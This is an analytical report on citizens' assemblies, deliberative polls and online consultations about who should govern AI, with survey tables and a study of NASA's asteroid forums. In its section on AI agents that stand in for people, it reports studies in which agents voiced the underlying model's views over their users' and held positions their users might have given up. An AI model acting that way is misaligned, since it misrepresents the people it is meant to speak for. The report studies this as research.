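Participants in a deliberative poll can put their own questions to the experts, but they can't add proposals to the questionnaire, because it has to be the same before and after. The poll therefore measures support only for proposals the organisers chose. In the glasses forum, participants couldn't rate an independent regulator, a court or a panel of citizens. Someone who wanted a privacy agency to set the rules could only support "governments", without knowing whether that included an agency. There was also no proposal to keep the glasses off the market, and the scenario in which everybody wears them was based on their being released. Members of a citizens' assembly would have had more room to object.

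Deliberative polling could easily cover the release of frontier models. Organisers could brief participants on the June 2026 suspension, let them question people from Anthropic and the Commerce Department, and ask them to rank the company, the Commerce Secretary, a judge and an independent evaluator. They could also test whether participants would accept a decision they disliked from their first choice.

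Companies have less reason to pay for that. *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, examines deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned. Companies naturally consult people on things they can change, such as whether a chatbot should remember past conversations, and the answers may improve the product. If users want more control over their glasses, Meta can add a settings menu, but a finding that someone else should approve the glasses could stop Meta from selling them.

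Participants also have no power over what happens next. Meta can ask several hundred people who should make the rules, publish their answers, and still make the rules itself. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to using these forums was "very real". A supporter of deliberative democracy who had seen Meta's process from the inside was excited by it, but argued in an article reposted by The Living Library that a truly democratic version would give participants more power and be more open to public view.

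## Citizens' assemblies on AI in Switzerland and the European Union

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met to write their own proposals on AI. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent audit body, a label for work made by humans and more money for sports clubs. They did not ask for a rule that nobody may release an AI system without permission, though they could have, because they were not limited to rating a list of options.

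### From 7,000 letters to 40 people

The AI Center at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, convened this citizens' assembly with a research group at the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in mini-publics, designed and ran it. The AI Center and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz paid for it.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses for recruitment. Each person received a letter inviting them to answer a questionnaire about AI and say whether they would give up four days for an assembly. Of the 734 who answered, 177 were willing and available, or about one in 40 of those invited. The share was much higher in Stanford's 2023 poll, which recruited from a survey panel.

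The organisers chose the 40 assembly members by a weighted lottery. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to meet them as closely as possible. If someone declined, they drew a replacement in the same way. The lottery partly corrected the imbalance among the volunteers. University graduates made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly. People who placed themselves at 8 or above on a left-right scale from 0 to 10 made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and only 8% of the assembly, or three people.

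The organisers didn't balance the group by attitude to AI, although their questionnaire had measured it. The members may have been more enthusiastic or more worried about AI than the people who didn't take part.

### Four days in Lausanne

The assembly met on the first and third weekends of November. On the first day, Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI Center, explained how AI works, what resources it needs and what Switzerland was doing in the field. Two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, then discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. Nobody from the Swiss People's Party, the largest in parliament and well to the right of both, took part. On the second day, the speakers were Salathé and Olga Baranova of CH++, an association that promotes scientific and technical expertise in politics.

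The members then discussed in small groups which issues mattered most, and a preference vote helped reduce the results to eight clusters. On the second weekend, the 40 members merged these into five issues and split into five groups of about eight people, each of which set the objectives for one issue. On the last day, they drafted proposals, debated them together, settled some choices by vote and edited the wording on a large screen.

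The organisers published no vote shares, so readers can't tell whether all 40 members wanted a given proposal or only 21. Satisfaction with the final report averaged 10.4 out of 11 among the 39 members who completed an exit survey, and nobody gave it a negative rating. A large minority is therefore unlikely to have objected to the package, but some members may have disliked individual proposals.

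### Who should act, and how

The report's cover gives a total of 20 proposals, but only 19 are numbered, both in the English translation and in EPFL AI Center's French original, the only wording the members approved. For each of the five issues, the members wrote two proposals "for society" and two "for policymakers", except that the last issue has only one for society.

The table counts each of the 19 proposals once, by the body that would have to act first and the main thing it would have to do. If the text names a body, the proposal counts under that body. If it names none, a proposal for policymakers counts under parliament if it mainly needs a law, a tax or a budget, and otherwise under the federal government, while a proposal for society counts under society at large. The one exception is a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI, which counts under AI companies because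 they would have to respect the refusal.

| Body asked to act | Inform, train or support people | Provide money | Change laws, rights or taxes | Create a body or scheme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Federal government | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Schools, universities, media and associations | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AI companies | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Society at large | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
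| Existing regulators or international bodies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 19 |

Another coder could reasonably put a few of these proposals in different categories. For example, one proposal that asks for both a law and an audit body counts here as a change in the law.

The two-column format produced the nearly even split between public authorities (10) and everyone else (9), so the split isn't evidence that the members wanted responsibility to be shared equally. The members addressed few demands to AI companies. Some other proposals would affect companies, such as a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, but parliament would have to impose it. This suggests that the members didn't expect much from asking companies to behave better. In the survey beforehand, only 10% of respondents had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly,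 compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 57% for universities.

None of the proposals would require approval before anyone uses an AI system. The closest calls for legislation and an independent body to audit "ethical compliance" and good practice, with a label for systems that pass. It doesn't specify whether the audit would come before or after release, what would happen to a system that failed, or whether the label would be mandatory. Companies could do without a voluntary label, but if the law made the label a condition of sale, the auditor would in effect be authorising deployment.

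### Answers that the survey didn't offer

The questionnaire had also asked who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI, and respondents could choose only one answer. The Swiss government came first with 31%, followed by "don't know" with 27% and independent oversight bodies, such as expert committees, with 17%. Technology companies received 6%.

The assembly proposed dividing the job. A new federal office would handle strategy, the independent auditor would do the checking, and politicians, experts and citizens would jointly assess whether the strategy was being carried out properly, perhaps through further citizens' assemblies. In the survey, a person who wanted this arrangement would have had to pick "the Swiss government" or "independent oversight bodies", and either answer would have misrepresented their view. This is the best argument for letting people write their own proposals.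 It also suggests that some of the disagreement in polls about who should be in charge arises because respondents have to give the whole job to one body.

Free-form discussion also shows which issues people consider part of the subject, including some that a pollster would be unlikely to ask about. The members proposed more funding for scouts, theatre and local sports clubs, so that people would keep meeting one another in a world full of AI.

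None of the members' proposals deals directly with the most powerful models, although 63% of survey respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 70% wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly. In their preamble, the members called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself, but they didn't turn this into a proposal. The lack of a proposal for a permit system is harder to interpret than a questionnaire answer would be, because the members didn't have to address the question. They may have considered a permit system and rejected it, never thought of it, or dropped it in favour of job losses and copyright when the list shrank from eight clusters to five issues.

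The assembly was also small and had no control group. Even a perfectly random sample of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and a second assembly might have chosen different issues. On average, members reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, as Stanford's participants had. The change was too large to put down to chance, but politeness to the hosts may explain some of it.

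EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* mentions Salathé's hope of extending the process to the whole of Switzerland. A good test would be to hold separate assemblies in the German- and Italian-speaking regions, with different lecturers and without showing participants the first list of proposals. If they also proposed a federal office and an independent auditor, it would be much harder to attribute those ideas to one group of eight people.

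### What two European panels asked for

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience was larger but had less to do with AI. Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* (2026) reports that recruiters knocked on doors in 150 randomly selected places across the EU. Organisers then drew members at random from those interested, balancing the group by characteristics such as gender, education and occupation. About 150 people from all 27 member states met over three weekends, one of them online. They finished on 22 November 2026 with 23 recommendations.

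The participants discussed democracy, and AI came up mainly as a threat to reliable information. According to Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*, a Romanian report of the results, the recommendations on technology ask for trustworthy information, safe online spaces and media education. The aim is for people to recognise manipulation and benefit from new technologies while the risks are properly managed. The summary does not say who should manage those risks, which is the question that matters for authorising AI. All 23 recommendations are addressed to the European Commission.

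An earlier panel came closer to the subject. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU, 60 Belgians drawn by lot spent three weekends discussing AI. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) presents their nine key messages in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*. The panel suggested exploring a European regulation that would require every use of AI to be assessed against set criteria, such as its environmental cost and its value to society. Suppliers whose products failed would pay a financial penalty, which the panel hoped would deter companies from launching useless applications. The penalty would not ban those products, so a rich enough company could pay it and continue to supply them.

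They also wanted the EU to treat deepfakes as high-risk under the AI Act, and were surprised that negotiators had put them in a lower category. This may be the most far-reaching request from any of the three groups, because a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. In many cases, though, the company can carry out the assessment itself.

The Belgian participants also said that neutral, independent experts should advise governments, but that elected officials should still make the final decisions and be open about how they use the advice. The participants were discussing laws and investment, which elected politicians already decide. Releases of individual models are a harder case, because any permit system would probably leave most decisions to unelected officials.

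### The convener's question

Petit and Oleart (2026) attended every session of the Belgian panel and of a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds, and their *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* is scathing about both. The Commission asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which ruled out the option of the EU not promoting them at all. Organisers showed participants a promotional video from Renault about its industrial metaverse, but presented no critical view alongside it. Only one of the 23 recommendations mentioned penalties for companies, and only one mentioned binding legislation. The Belgian organisers likewise took AI's development for granted by asking what direction it should take in Europe.

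Their criticism of the questions is convincing. They also argue that the panels served to build support for policies that large technology companies had already shaped. Some of the Belgian results fit this, such as the call for much more investment in European AI. But the same panel described technology monopolies as a danger to democracy and objected to part of a law that the EU had only just negotiated, which a group steered into agreement would be unlikely to do. Observers can show that a question was narrow, but someone would have to put a broader question to a second panel to find out how much that mattered.

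Something similar may have happened at the Commission's panel on preparing for crises, which came before the one on democracy. Its members produced 20 recommendations but said very little about war. The Brussels Times' *'An eye-opener'* reports that an expert who had advised them said the subject was perhaps "out of scope".

Citizens' panels also tend to address their recommendations to the body that convened them. Missions Publiques' *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience* lists the questions for the 2026 panel, one of which was what the EU should do so that everyone can take part in democracy. That question naturally led to recommendations to the Commission, so they don't show that participants preferred the Commission to their national governments or the courts.

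EPFL, the university that convened the Lausanne assembly, had no power to carry out most of the proposals but could benefit from one of them. The members asked for lasting public funding for AI research, and their examples included EPFL, which they named first, and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped to build. They may have wanted this whoever convened the assembly, since respondents to the survey trusted universities more than any other body. The members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but this shows only that they noticed no bias. A lecturer can make research funding seem important without saying anything unfair. EPFL could easily have invited someone who thought the money would be better spent elsewhere.

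### What officials did with the results

The Swiss proposals are not binding. The EPFL AI Center calls them a working basis for academic and political debate, and promises to publicise them and look for ways to incorporate them into future initiatives. No official committed to responding to them, and there is no public sign that the federal government has taken up the proposals for an AI office or an audit body.

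Members of the 2026 European panel handed their recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and democracy. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission said the recommendations would inform its work and build on its existing democracy strategy. It is too early to expect more, and iDNES.cz's *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky* (2026) pointed out before the final session that handing over recommendations doesn't in itself create new rules.

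Three months after the panel on virtual worlds ended, the Commission published its strategy on the subject. Petit and Oleart found that the strategy acknowledged the panel but mostly kept its ideas separate, citing recommendations where they supported the Commission's own arguments. The Belgian panel had even less room to change the AI Act, the main law on its subject, because negotiators had agreed on it two months before the panel first met. Its members could still hope to influence the EU's priorities for the next five years. They wrote, "We believe that, as citizens, we have done our bit," and asked politicians to follow up on their work.

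## Online consultations on who should govern AI

The Belgian panel heard from 60 people and the Swiss assembly from 40, while an online consultation can easily hear from a thousand. OpenAI paid for an early one in 2023. Its participants mostly agreed on who should be kept from controlling AI, but they did not agree on who should control it.

### The Recursive Public

In May 2023 OpenAI announced a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. The programme received nearly 1,000 applications and gave ten teams $100,000 each, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One of the ten projects was the Recursive Public, run by the think tank Chatham House, the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a volunteer community that has organised online consultations on Taiwanese policy.

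According to mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024), one opening question was what should be "top of the agenda" as humanity develops and deploys AI. The team didn't ask directly who should make decisions about AI, but views on this came up in the statements that people voted on.

In *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), 528 people joined an international group, 327 a youth group and 212 a Taiwanese group. Anyone could join the international group through a website, which the team advertised on social media and in newsletters, including one for effective altruists in London. Members came from 52 countries, but 52% were from the UK, 52% worked in or around AI, and about 65% were men.

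The consultation's percentages describe only the people who took part, because the team wasn't trying to recruit a cross-section of the public. vTaiwan usually aims to get every interested party into the discussion. When it dealt with Uber, for example, it made sure to include Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and policymakers.

Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements using Polis, open-source software that groups people who vote alike. Support from opposing groups is a stricter test than overall popularity. For example, if all 80 voters in one group agree with a statement and all 20 in another disagree, the statement has 80% support overall but none in the smaller group.

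The Recursive Public's main figures measure overall popularity. In the international group, 307 of 389 statements reached 70% agreement and 171 reached 90%. The question was so broad that Polis found no very distinct groups, so there was little disagreement between groups to bridge. The votes were also thinly spread. Participants agreed by 83 votes to 4 that global AI regulation should involve civil society, academia, industry and open-source developers, but most of the 528 members did not vote for or against it.

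The team looked for common themes by keeping statements on which more than 75% of voters gave the same answer and using an AI tool to sort them by topic. Voters rejected putting all AI development under a single company or state. They also rejected having a world government or global agency supervise AI, but supported a permanent global forum on regulation. They thought companies should report on the safety of their models, and agreed by 75 votes to 6 that laws were needed to make the use of AI transparent.

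Their opposition to a global agency seems to conflict with the University of Melbourne and KPMG's finding that 76% of people across 47 countries agreed with international regulation. The consultation participants were unusual, but the results may also differ because people can want countries to agree on rules without wanting a body that could overrule their own government.

About 40 people in the Taiwanese group also met in person. Most agreed that AI companies shouldn't determine whether a model's output is biased, but they argued heavily over who should. The youth group, which discussed whether AI should adapt to local laws and cultures, reached 70% agreement on only 2 of 51 statements. Devine and colleagues conclude that consensus on AI governance may break down when people face narrower decisions. Authorising a particular model is a very narrow decision, so the 307 popular statements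 are a poor guide to how much people would agree about it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with public input

vTaiwan and Chatham House had proposed presenting their findings to leaders at the AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023. In their usual process, Taiwan's parliament makes the final decision. The Recursive Public had no such endpoint, and its results went to OpenAI.

In January 2024 OpenAI published lessons from the ten projects. From the Recursive Public and another project, it concluded that people were interested in using AI to improve democracy but wary of giving too much power to AI systems and their developers. OpenAI also announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input on how its models behave, and planned pilots using the grant teams' prototypes. This was a real commitment of staff, but it covered only the models' behaviour, and OpenAI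 didn't offer to share any of its power over their release.

Devine and colleagues suggested that OpenAI could begin by inviting several communities to consider one concrete company decision and giving them "limited but novel decision-making power" over it. A company could try this with a minor release before anyone proposed it for a frontier model.

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project also used Polis, but recruited a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. The Strategist's *The people’s AI will strengthen, not scupper, democracy* describes how participants drafted a constitution, a set of written principles for training an AI model. They considered statements about issues such as whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Participants could shape the rules a model learned but had no say in whether Anthropic released it. The release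 decision is separate, because a model can follow every rule the public wrote and still be too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release safely.

### Thinking AI would decide better, but not wanting it to decide

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations about AI held on the platform Remesh. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes how participants in such a dialogue learn about an issue, answer open-ended questions, and rate some of one another's answers. Participants cannot read every answer, so software uses these ratings to estimate how much each person would agree with the answers they did not rate. The agreement percentages for open-ended questions are therefore partly predictions, unlike those for multiple-choice questions.

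Round 9, in 2026, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled, only 3.7% chose an AI that decided for them, while 49.7% chose an AI that helped them understand the issues while they made the decision themselves.

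About a third of participants must therefore have thought that AI could make better decisions than politicians but not chosen to let it decide for their community. The distinction between trust and perceived legitimacy explains this well. People may think an AI system is competent, or have a low opinion of politicians, without believing that the system has a right to decide. Most participants (65.8%) said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate than humans, and 70.6% said the same about setting criminal sentences. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with one participant's explanation that humans should decide because they are the ones affected.

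That reasoning could apply to companies too. A model's developer may understand it best, but its release also affects the people whose bank or hospital it might be used to attack. However, the Collective Intelligence Project's question compared AI with human decision-makers, and only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them either. Many participants wanted to make community decisions themselves, which is possible for a local park but much harder for a release that affects people worldwide.

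### Comparing the rounds

The share who think AI could make better decisions has hardly changed between rounds. The table shows that published accounts differ more on trust. The Round 4 figures come from Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. The rest come from three Collective Intelligence Project accounts: *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* for Round 6, *People are relying on AI for emotional support* for the combined figures, and *How the World Lives with AI* for the first seven rounds. A dash means the account gives no percentage.

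| Rounds | AI could decide better | Trust AI chatbots | Trust AI companies | Trust elected officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4, 2025 | 38% | 58% | about 35% | 28% |
| Round 6, 2025 | 38% | – | – | – |
| Rounds 3, 4 and 6 combined | 38% | 50% | – | – |
| 2025 index, seven rounds | 37% | 55% | about 34% | – |
| Round 9, 2026 | 36.6% | – | – | – |

Even the first column doesn't show a reliable trend. Some accounts compare AI with "elected representatives" and others with "government representatives", a term that also covers civil servants. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports slightly more agreement in each round between March and August 2025, but any increase was tiny.

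The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. That figure is probably a mistake. It is about 20 points higher than in any other account, and 58% was the share who trusted their chatbot in Round 4, so someone may have attached the number to the wrong question. The 2025 index describes 58% as the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives. The Round 4 results don't show that either, because a person who trusts both may trust them equally.

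In every account that gives both figures, people trust chatbots much more than the companies that make them. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 56.6% of people trusted AI chatbots and 15.5% distrusted them, while 34.6% trusted AI companies and 36.9% distrusted them. Part of the 22-point gap in trust may come from the wording of the questions. The project asked whether chatbots would act in people's best interests, but whether companies would "do what is right". A chatbot can easily meet the first standard by giving someone good advice on a tax form, whereas people answering the second question are more likely to think about everything a company does.

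The comparison with faith and community leaders is fairer, because that question also asked about people's best interests. On that question, 44.2% trusted these leaders, about 12 points less than chatbots. In Round 6, family doctors ranked highest, followed by chatbots, with elected representatives and civil servants near the bottom. None of these accounts includes a rating for an international body such as the United Nations, so they can't show whether people who distrust companies and their own government would prefer an international regulator.

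### Who the thousand people are

The Collective Intelligence Project cautioned in its account of Round 9 that the survey was not a nationally representative poll, though it has also called its participants "a representative sample of the globe". It recruited people for the round through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They were mostly urban and used to digital technology, and 67% were under 35.

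Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how well the first seven rounds matched the world's population. Hadfield works at the Collective Intelligence Project, so it is to the organisation's credit that the results are unflattering. The index compares each group's share of the sample, *p*, with its share of the population, *q*:

index = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between *p* and *q*, ignoring minus signs)

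If half the population is rural but only a tenth of the sample is, the differences are 0.4 for rural people and 0.4 for urban people, so the index is 0.6. A perfect match would score 1.

Researchers can correct the imbalance by giving rural answers more weight, but the result then becomes less certain because it depends heavily on a few people's answers. The effective sample size is the number of respondents divided by the sum of *q*² ÷ *p* across the groups. In the example this sum is 0.25 ÷ 0.1 + 0.25 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.8, so 1,000 respondents give about as much precision as a random sample of 360.

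When Hadfield divided people by country, gender and age together, the seven rounds scored 0.34 on average, compared with a best possible score of about 0.79 for 1,000 people. The average round had 1,075 people but an effective size of 189, after a further deduction for respondents whom Hadfield couldn't match to a population group. If Round 9 was similar, the 36.6% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the small differences between rounds can't be distinguished from sampling error.

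Larger surveys can represent the world less well but give more precise answers. The World Values Survey, which interviews tens of thousands of people per round in fewer countries, scored only 0.20 on the same index but had an average effective sample size of 5,695. Global Dialogues covers more countries, which is useful for finding out what kinds of opinion exist.

The most worrying bias, which neither measure captures, is that people who take part may think about AI differently from people who don't, as with Stanford's volunteers. Weighting can't correct for this. Some of OpenAI's grant teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. The true share of people who think AI would decide better than politicians may therefore be well below 36.6%, though it could be higher where politicians are especially unpopular.

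### AI agents that stand in for people

Reading, writing and voting take time, so even an online consultation can cover only a few questions. Some researchers want AI agents to take part on people's behalf. These agents might also help with larger schemes, such as the political theorist Hélène Landemore's plan for a mass consultation run by AI.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested the idea at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. An agent interviews a person about a policy question, then argues for that person in a written discussion with other agents. After each round of messages, a separate AI system redrafts the group's policy. At first, the agents wrote policies in their own words, but they agreed so quickly that every discussion ended as early as possible. To create real disagreement, the researchers had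 the agents divide a budget among four priorities instead. For AI and privacy, for example, one priority was limiting government surveillance.

In the main experiment, 746 American participants each tried three processes in random order and rated their satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 7.6 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

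Anthis and colleagues emphasise that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation. This figure comes from a questionnaire participants filled in after each process. It falls to about 58% when participants compared the three processes directly, and to only 40% in the ratings they gave during the discussions. On fairness, the agents closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

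Participants who took part directly held their discussion with four AI agents playing invented characters, rather than with other people. One found it hard to keep up with "the AI bots". Participants split about evenly when asked to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, but they hadn't tried the human discussion.

The evidence that agents matched the people they represented comes mostly from those people's own reports. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and hadn't said things they wouldn't say. This is encouraging, but people may not notice when their agent makes a concession they would have refused. A stronger test would have the person and the agent separately discuss the same topic with the same opponents, and compare the positions they reached.

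An agent may also defend an opinion its owner would have given up. Participants changed their budgets by an average of 15.4 points out of 100 after taking part directly, and by 13.9 points after an agent took part for them. In the second case, the agent had already finished arguing for the old budget. This is a serious problem for deliberation, which is supposed to give people a chance to change their minds.

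In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a public website where AI agents can join discussions without their users present. They measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes about their users had an average similarity score of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those based on a fresh interview about the topic, though only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes about a user didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The agents were probably expressing the underlying model's view of the subject at least as much as their users' views.

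### Could agents authorise a release?

One clear advantage of pluralistic agents in decisions about frontier models is that governments and companies might show them classified test results that can't be shown to the public. An agent could then argue for its user's attitude to risk with full knowledge of the results. However, the user would have to accept the agent's conclusion without seeing the evidence, and could hardly tell whether the agent had represented them well.

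The agents also had unequal influence. In 5,947 discussions with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues measured how close the group's budget came to what each person wanted. Agents moved the result closer to their own side when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later in the discussion. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those based on four other companies' models. Competitors would have good reason to object to this advantage if an Anthropic product were up for approval. Organisers could limit the length of messages and give everyone the same model, but one company's model would then represent the entire public.

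People can authorise someone to act for them, as shareholders do when they appoint a proxy to vote. An AI agent might gain authority in a similar way if its user chose it, could correct it and could withdraw it before the decision. The Collective Intelligence Project is testing how well AI models predict the answers of particular demographic groups. A regulator could use accurate predictions to foresee that a decision will be unpopular, but the model would have no authority to represent those groups because their members were never asked to agree to it.

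So far, few people seem willing to hand over that authority. In Round 9, 26.6% were comfortable with an AI representing their arguments, but only 9.5% with an AI attending a meeting in their place, and 13.5% would base new policy or rules on common ground identified by AI. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues rated the process as fair, but they were dividing an imaginary budget and did not have to accept the release of a product they wanted banned.

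### Sponsors and the duty to respond

AI companies have paid for or helped with much of this work. OpenAI funded the Recursive Public, and Google DeepMind researchers ran the experiment with agents. The Collective Intelligence Project lists Google's charitable arm among its funders and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research among its partners. Partners may submit questions for Global Dialogues, according to the project's *Global Dialogues*.

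There is little sign that sponsors suppressed awkward answers. The Recursive Public let participants criticise the power of AI companies, and the Collective Intelligence Project publicises how few people trust those companies. Sponsors have more influence over the subject of a consultation and what happens afterwards. OpenAI invited proposals on the rules AI systems should follow, so it was unlikely to receive a plan for giving someone else its power to release those systems.

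The Collective Intelligence Project hopes that by 2027 several governments and AI companies will use tests based on public priorities when deciding whether to release or buy a model. It says its evaluations already influenced companies' release planning in 2025, but it names no release that a company delayed or changed as a result. A company that adopted the tests would still decide how much a poor result mattered, unless a law or contract required the model to pass before release.

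Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argues in World Summit AI's *Who controls AI?* that other countries can copy consultation software more easily than "a response path". A company could create one by announcing beforehand which decision a consultation will inform and promising to publish its reasons if it decides against the result. The company would still be in charge, but participants could check whether it had listened. In Round 9, 48.7% of people said one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything.

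## NASA's citizen forums on asteroids and the problem of technical choices

In November 2014, researchers asked 186 Americans in Phoenix and Boston which of two ways of fetching rock from an asteroid was better, a choice NASA had to make. Few people in the consultations on AI were advising on an imminent decision, but these participants came close. They also discussed how to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth and who should be in charge. They got some of the facts wrong, but their answers mostly varied with the size of the danger. Many respected NASA's expertise, but few wanted it to act alone.

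### Who came and what they heard

ECAST (Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology), a network of universities, science museums and policy researchers, organised the forums. It advertised online and in the press, and 466 people applied. Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues (2015) report in *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* that the organisers tried to match each state's population and gave low priority to people with ties to NASA or space groups. Participants received $100, according to *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, an account in Issues in Science and Technology by some of those involved.

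The final report describes the participants as closely matching the two states' populations, except that people without a high school diploma were underrepresented. This overstates the match. In Boston, 77% had a university degree, compared with 39% of adults in Massachusetts, and 3% were 65 or older, compared with 18%. Across both cities, 38% called themselves liberal and 12% conservative, compared with 21% and 40% nationally. Tomblin and colleagues do warn readers not to treat the votes as American public opinion.

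Participants received background papers a few days beforehand, and the day began with a 40-minute planetarium show. Each of the four sessions that followed included a short video, a discussion at tables of six to eight people with a trained facilitator, and a vote. Tables could send questions to NASA experts, whose answers appeared on a screen for everyone. NASA managers also helped choose the questions and reviewed outlines of the briefing, so the agency influenced nearly everything the participants heard.

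### How the answers changed with the threat

The first session was about finding dangerous asteroids. About 88% of participants preferred telescopes in space, at roughly $500 million each, to keeping or expanding the cheaper network on the ground. This isn't strong evidence of what people would pay, because nobody had to give anything up. Participants at only three of the 27 tables asked whether there would be enough money or where it would come from.

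In the second session, participants voted on how to respond to an asteroid heading for Earth. They could choose any combination of civil defence (warning people and preparing for the impact), a kinetic impactor (a spacecraft that rams the asteroid), a nuclear explosion, or no action. For distant threats, they could also propose a gravity tractor, a spacecraft that flies beside the asteroid for years and slowly pulls it off course.

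All participants considered an impact four years away. Half then considered a continental disaster 20 years away, and the other half considered a "planet-killer". The organisers changed details of each scenario and asked again. The table shows the share of participants who chose each response in nine of the ten versions.

| Threat | Civil defence | Kinetic impactor | Nuclear explosion | No action |
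|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years away, 25–100 metres wide, 75% chance of impact | 76% | 67% | 57% | 4% |
| Same, 25% chance | 72% | 62% | 41% | 6% |
| Same, 75% chance, probably near North America | 77% | 63% | 65% | 1% |
| 4 years away, 500–1,000 metres wide, 75% chance | 61% | 42% | 86% | 5% |
| 20 years away, continental disaster, 50% chance | 43% | 60% | 73% | 2% |
| Same, 10% chance | 44% | 49% | 41% | 21% |
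| 20 years away, planet-killer, 10% chance | 40% | 48% | 70% | 6% |
| Same, 50% chance | 43% | 44% | 75% | 6% |
| Planet-killer 50–100 years away, 10% chance | 25% | 43% | 39% | 15% |

When the asteroid threatened a continent, support for a nuclear explosion was 32 percentage points lower at a 10% chance of impact than at a 50% chance. When it threatened the whole planet, the difference was only about four points. Most participants seem to have thought that a 10% chance of losing everybody justified a nuclear explosion. The comparison is rough because each half of the participants had only about 90 people, and one half began with the higher chance and the other with the lower.

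Support for a nuclear explosion also depended on time. It was 70% when the planet-killer was 20 years away and 39% when it was 50 to 100 years away. Tomblin and colleagues connect the low figure with the low chance of impact, but that chance was 10% in both versions. More likely, participants expected a better option to emerge, and for the distant threats they commonly suggested studying the problem further.

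The reasoning behind the votes was less reliable. One person wrote that a lower chance of impact made their strategy more certain to work. Others worried about radioactive fragments falling to Earth, although participants had been told in the briefing that the explosion would happen years before the asteroid arrived. But the organisers also counted 18 difficulties that participants raised without prompting from the briefing, such as a launch failing with a nuclear warhead on board.

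### Trusting NASA without putting it in charge

After discussing telescopes, and again for each main scenario, participants chose which bodies should lead. They could choose as many as they liked.

| Who should lead | Finding asteroids | 4-year threat | 20-year threat to a continent | 20-year planet-killer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA alone | 28% | 18% | 16% | 18% |
| A new US office | 26% | 20% | 23% | 14% |
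| A US-led international partnership | 61% | 50% | 54% | 56% |
| An international consortium that includes NASA | 57% | 62% | 76% | 69% |
| Private industry | 35% | 10% | 14% | 30% |
| The international scientific community | 39% | 16% | 19% | 17% |

(The 39% is a calculation from the figures for the two cities, because the published total doesn't match them.)

Participants' preferred course of action varied a good deal among the three threats, but their choice of leader did not differ significantly. Their choice of leader did change clearly between finding asteroids and deflecting them. Tomblin and colleagues take this as a sign that more information can alter people's views on governance. That may be true, but the task had also changed, and someone could reasonably let a company run a telescope but not launch a nuclear weapon.

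Their other explanation is that nuclear weapons made people think of other countries. Of the 27 written comments on the first scenario that mentioned governance, 26 concerned nuclear weapons. This is at most weak evidence, because nobody asked participants to explain their choice of leader.

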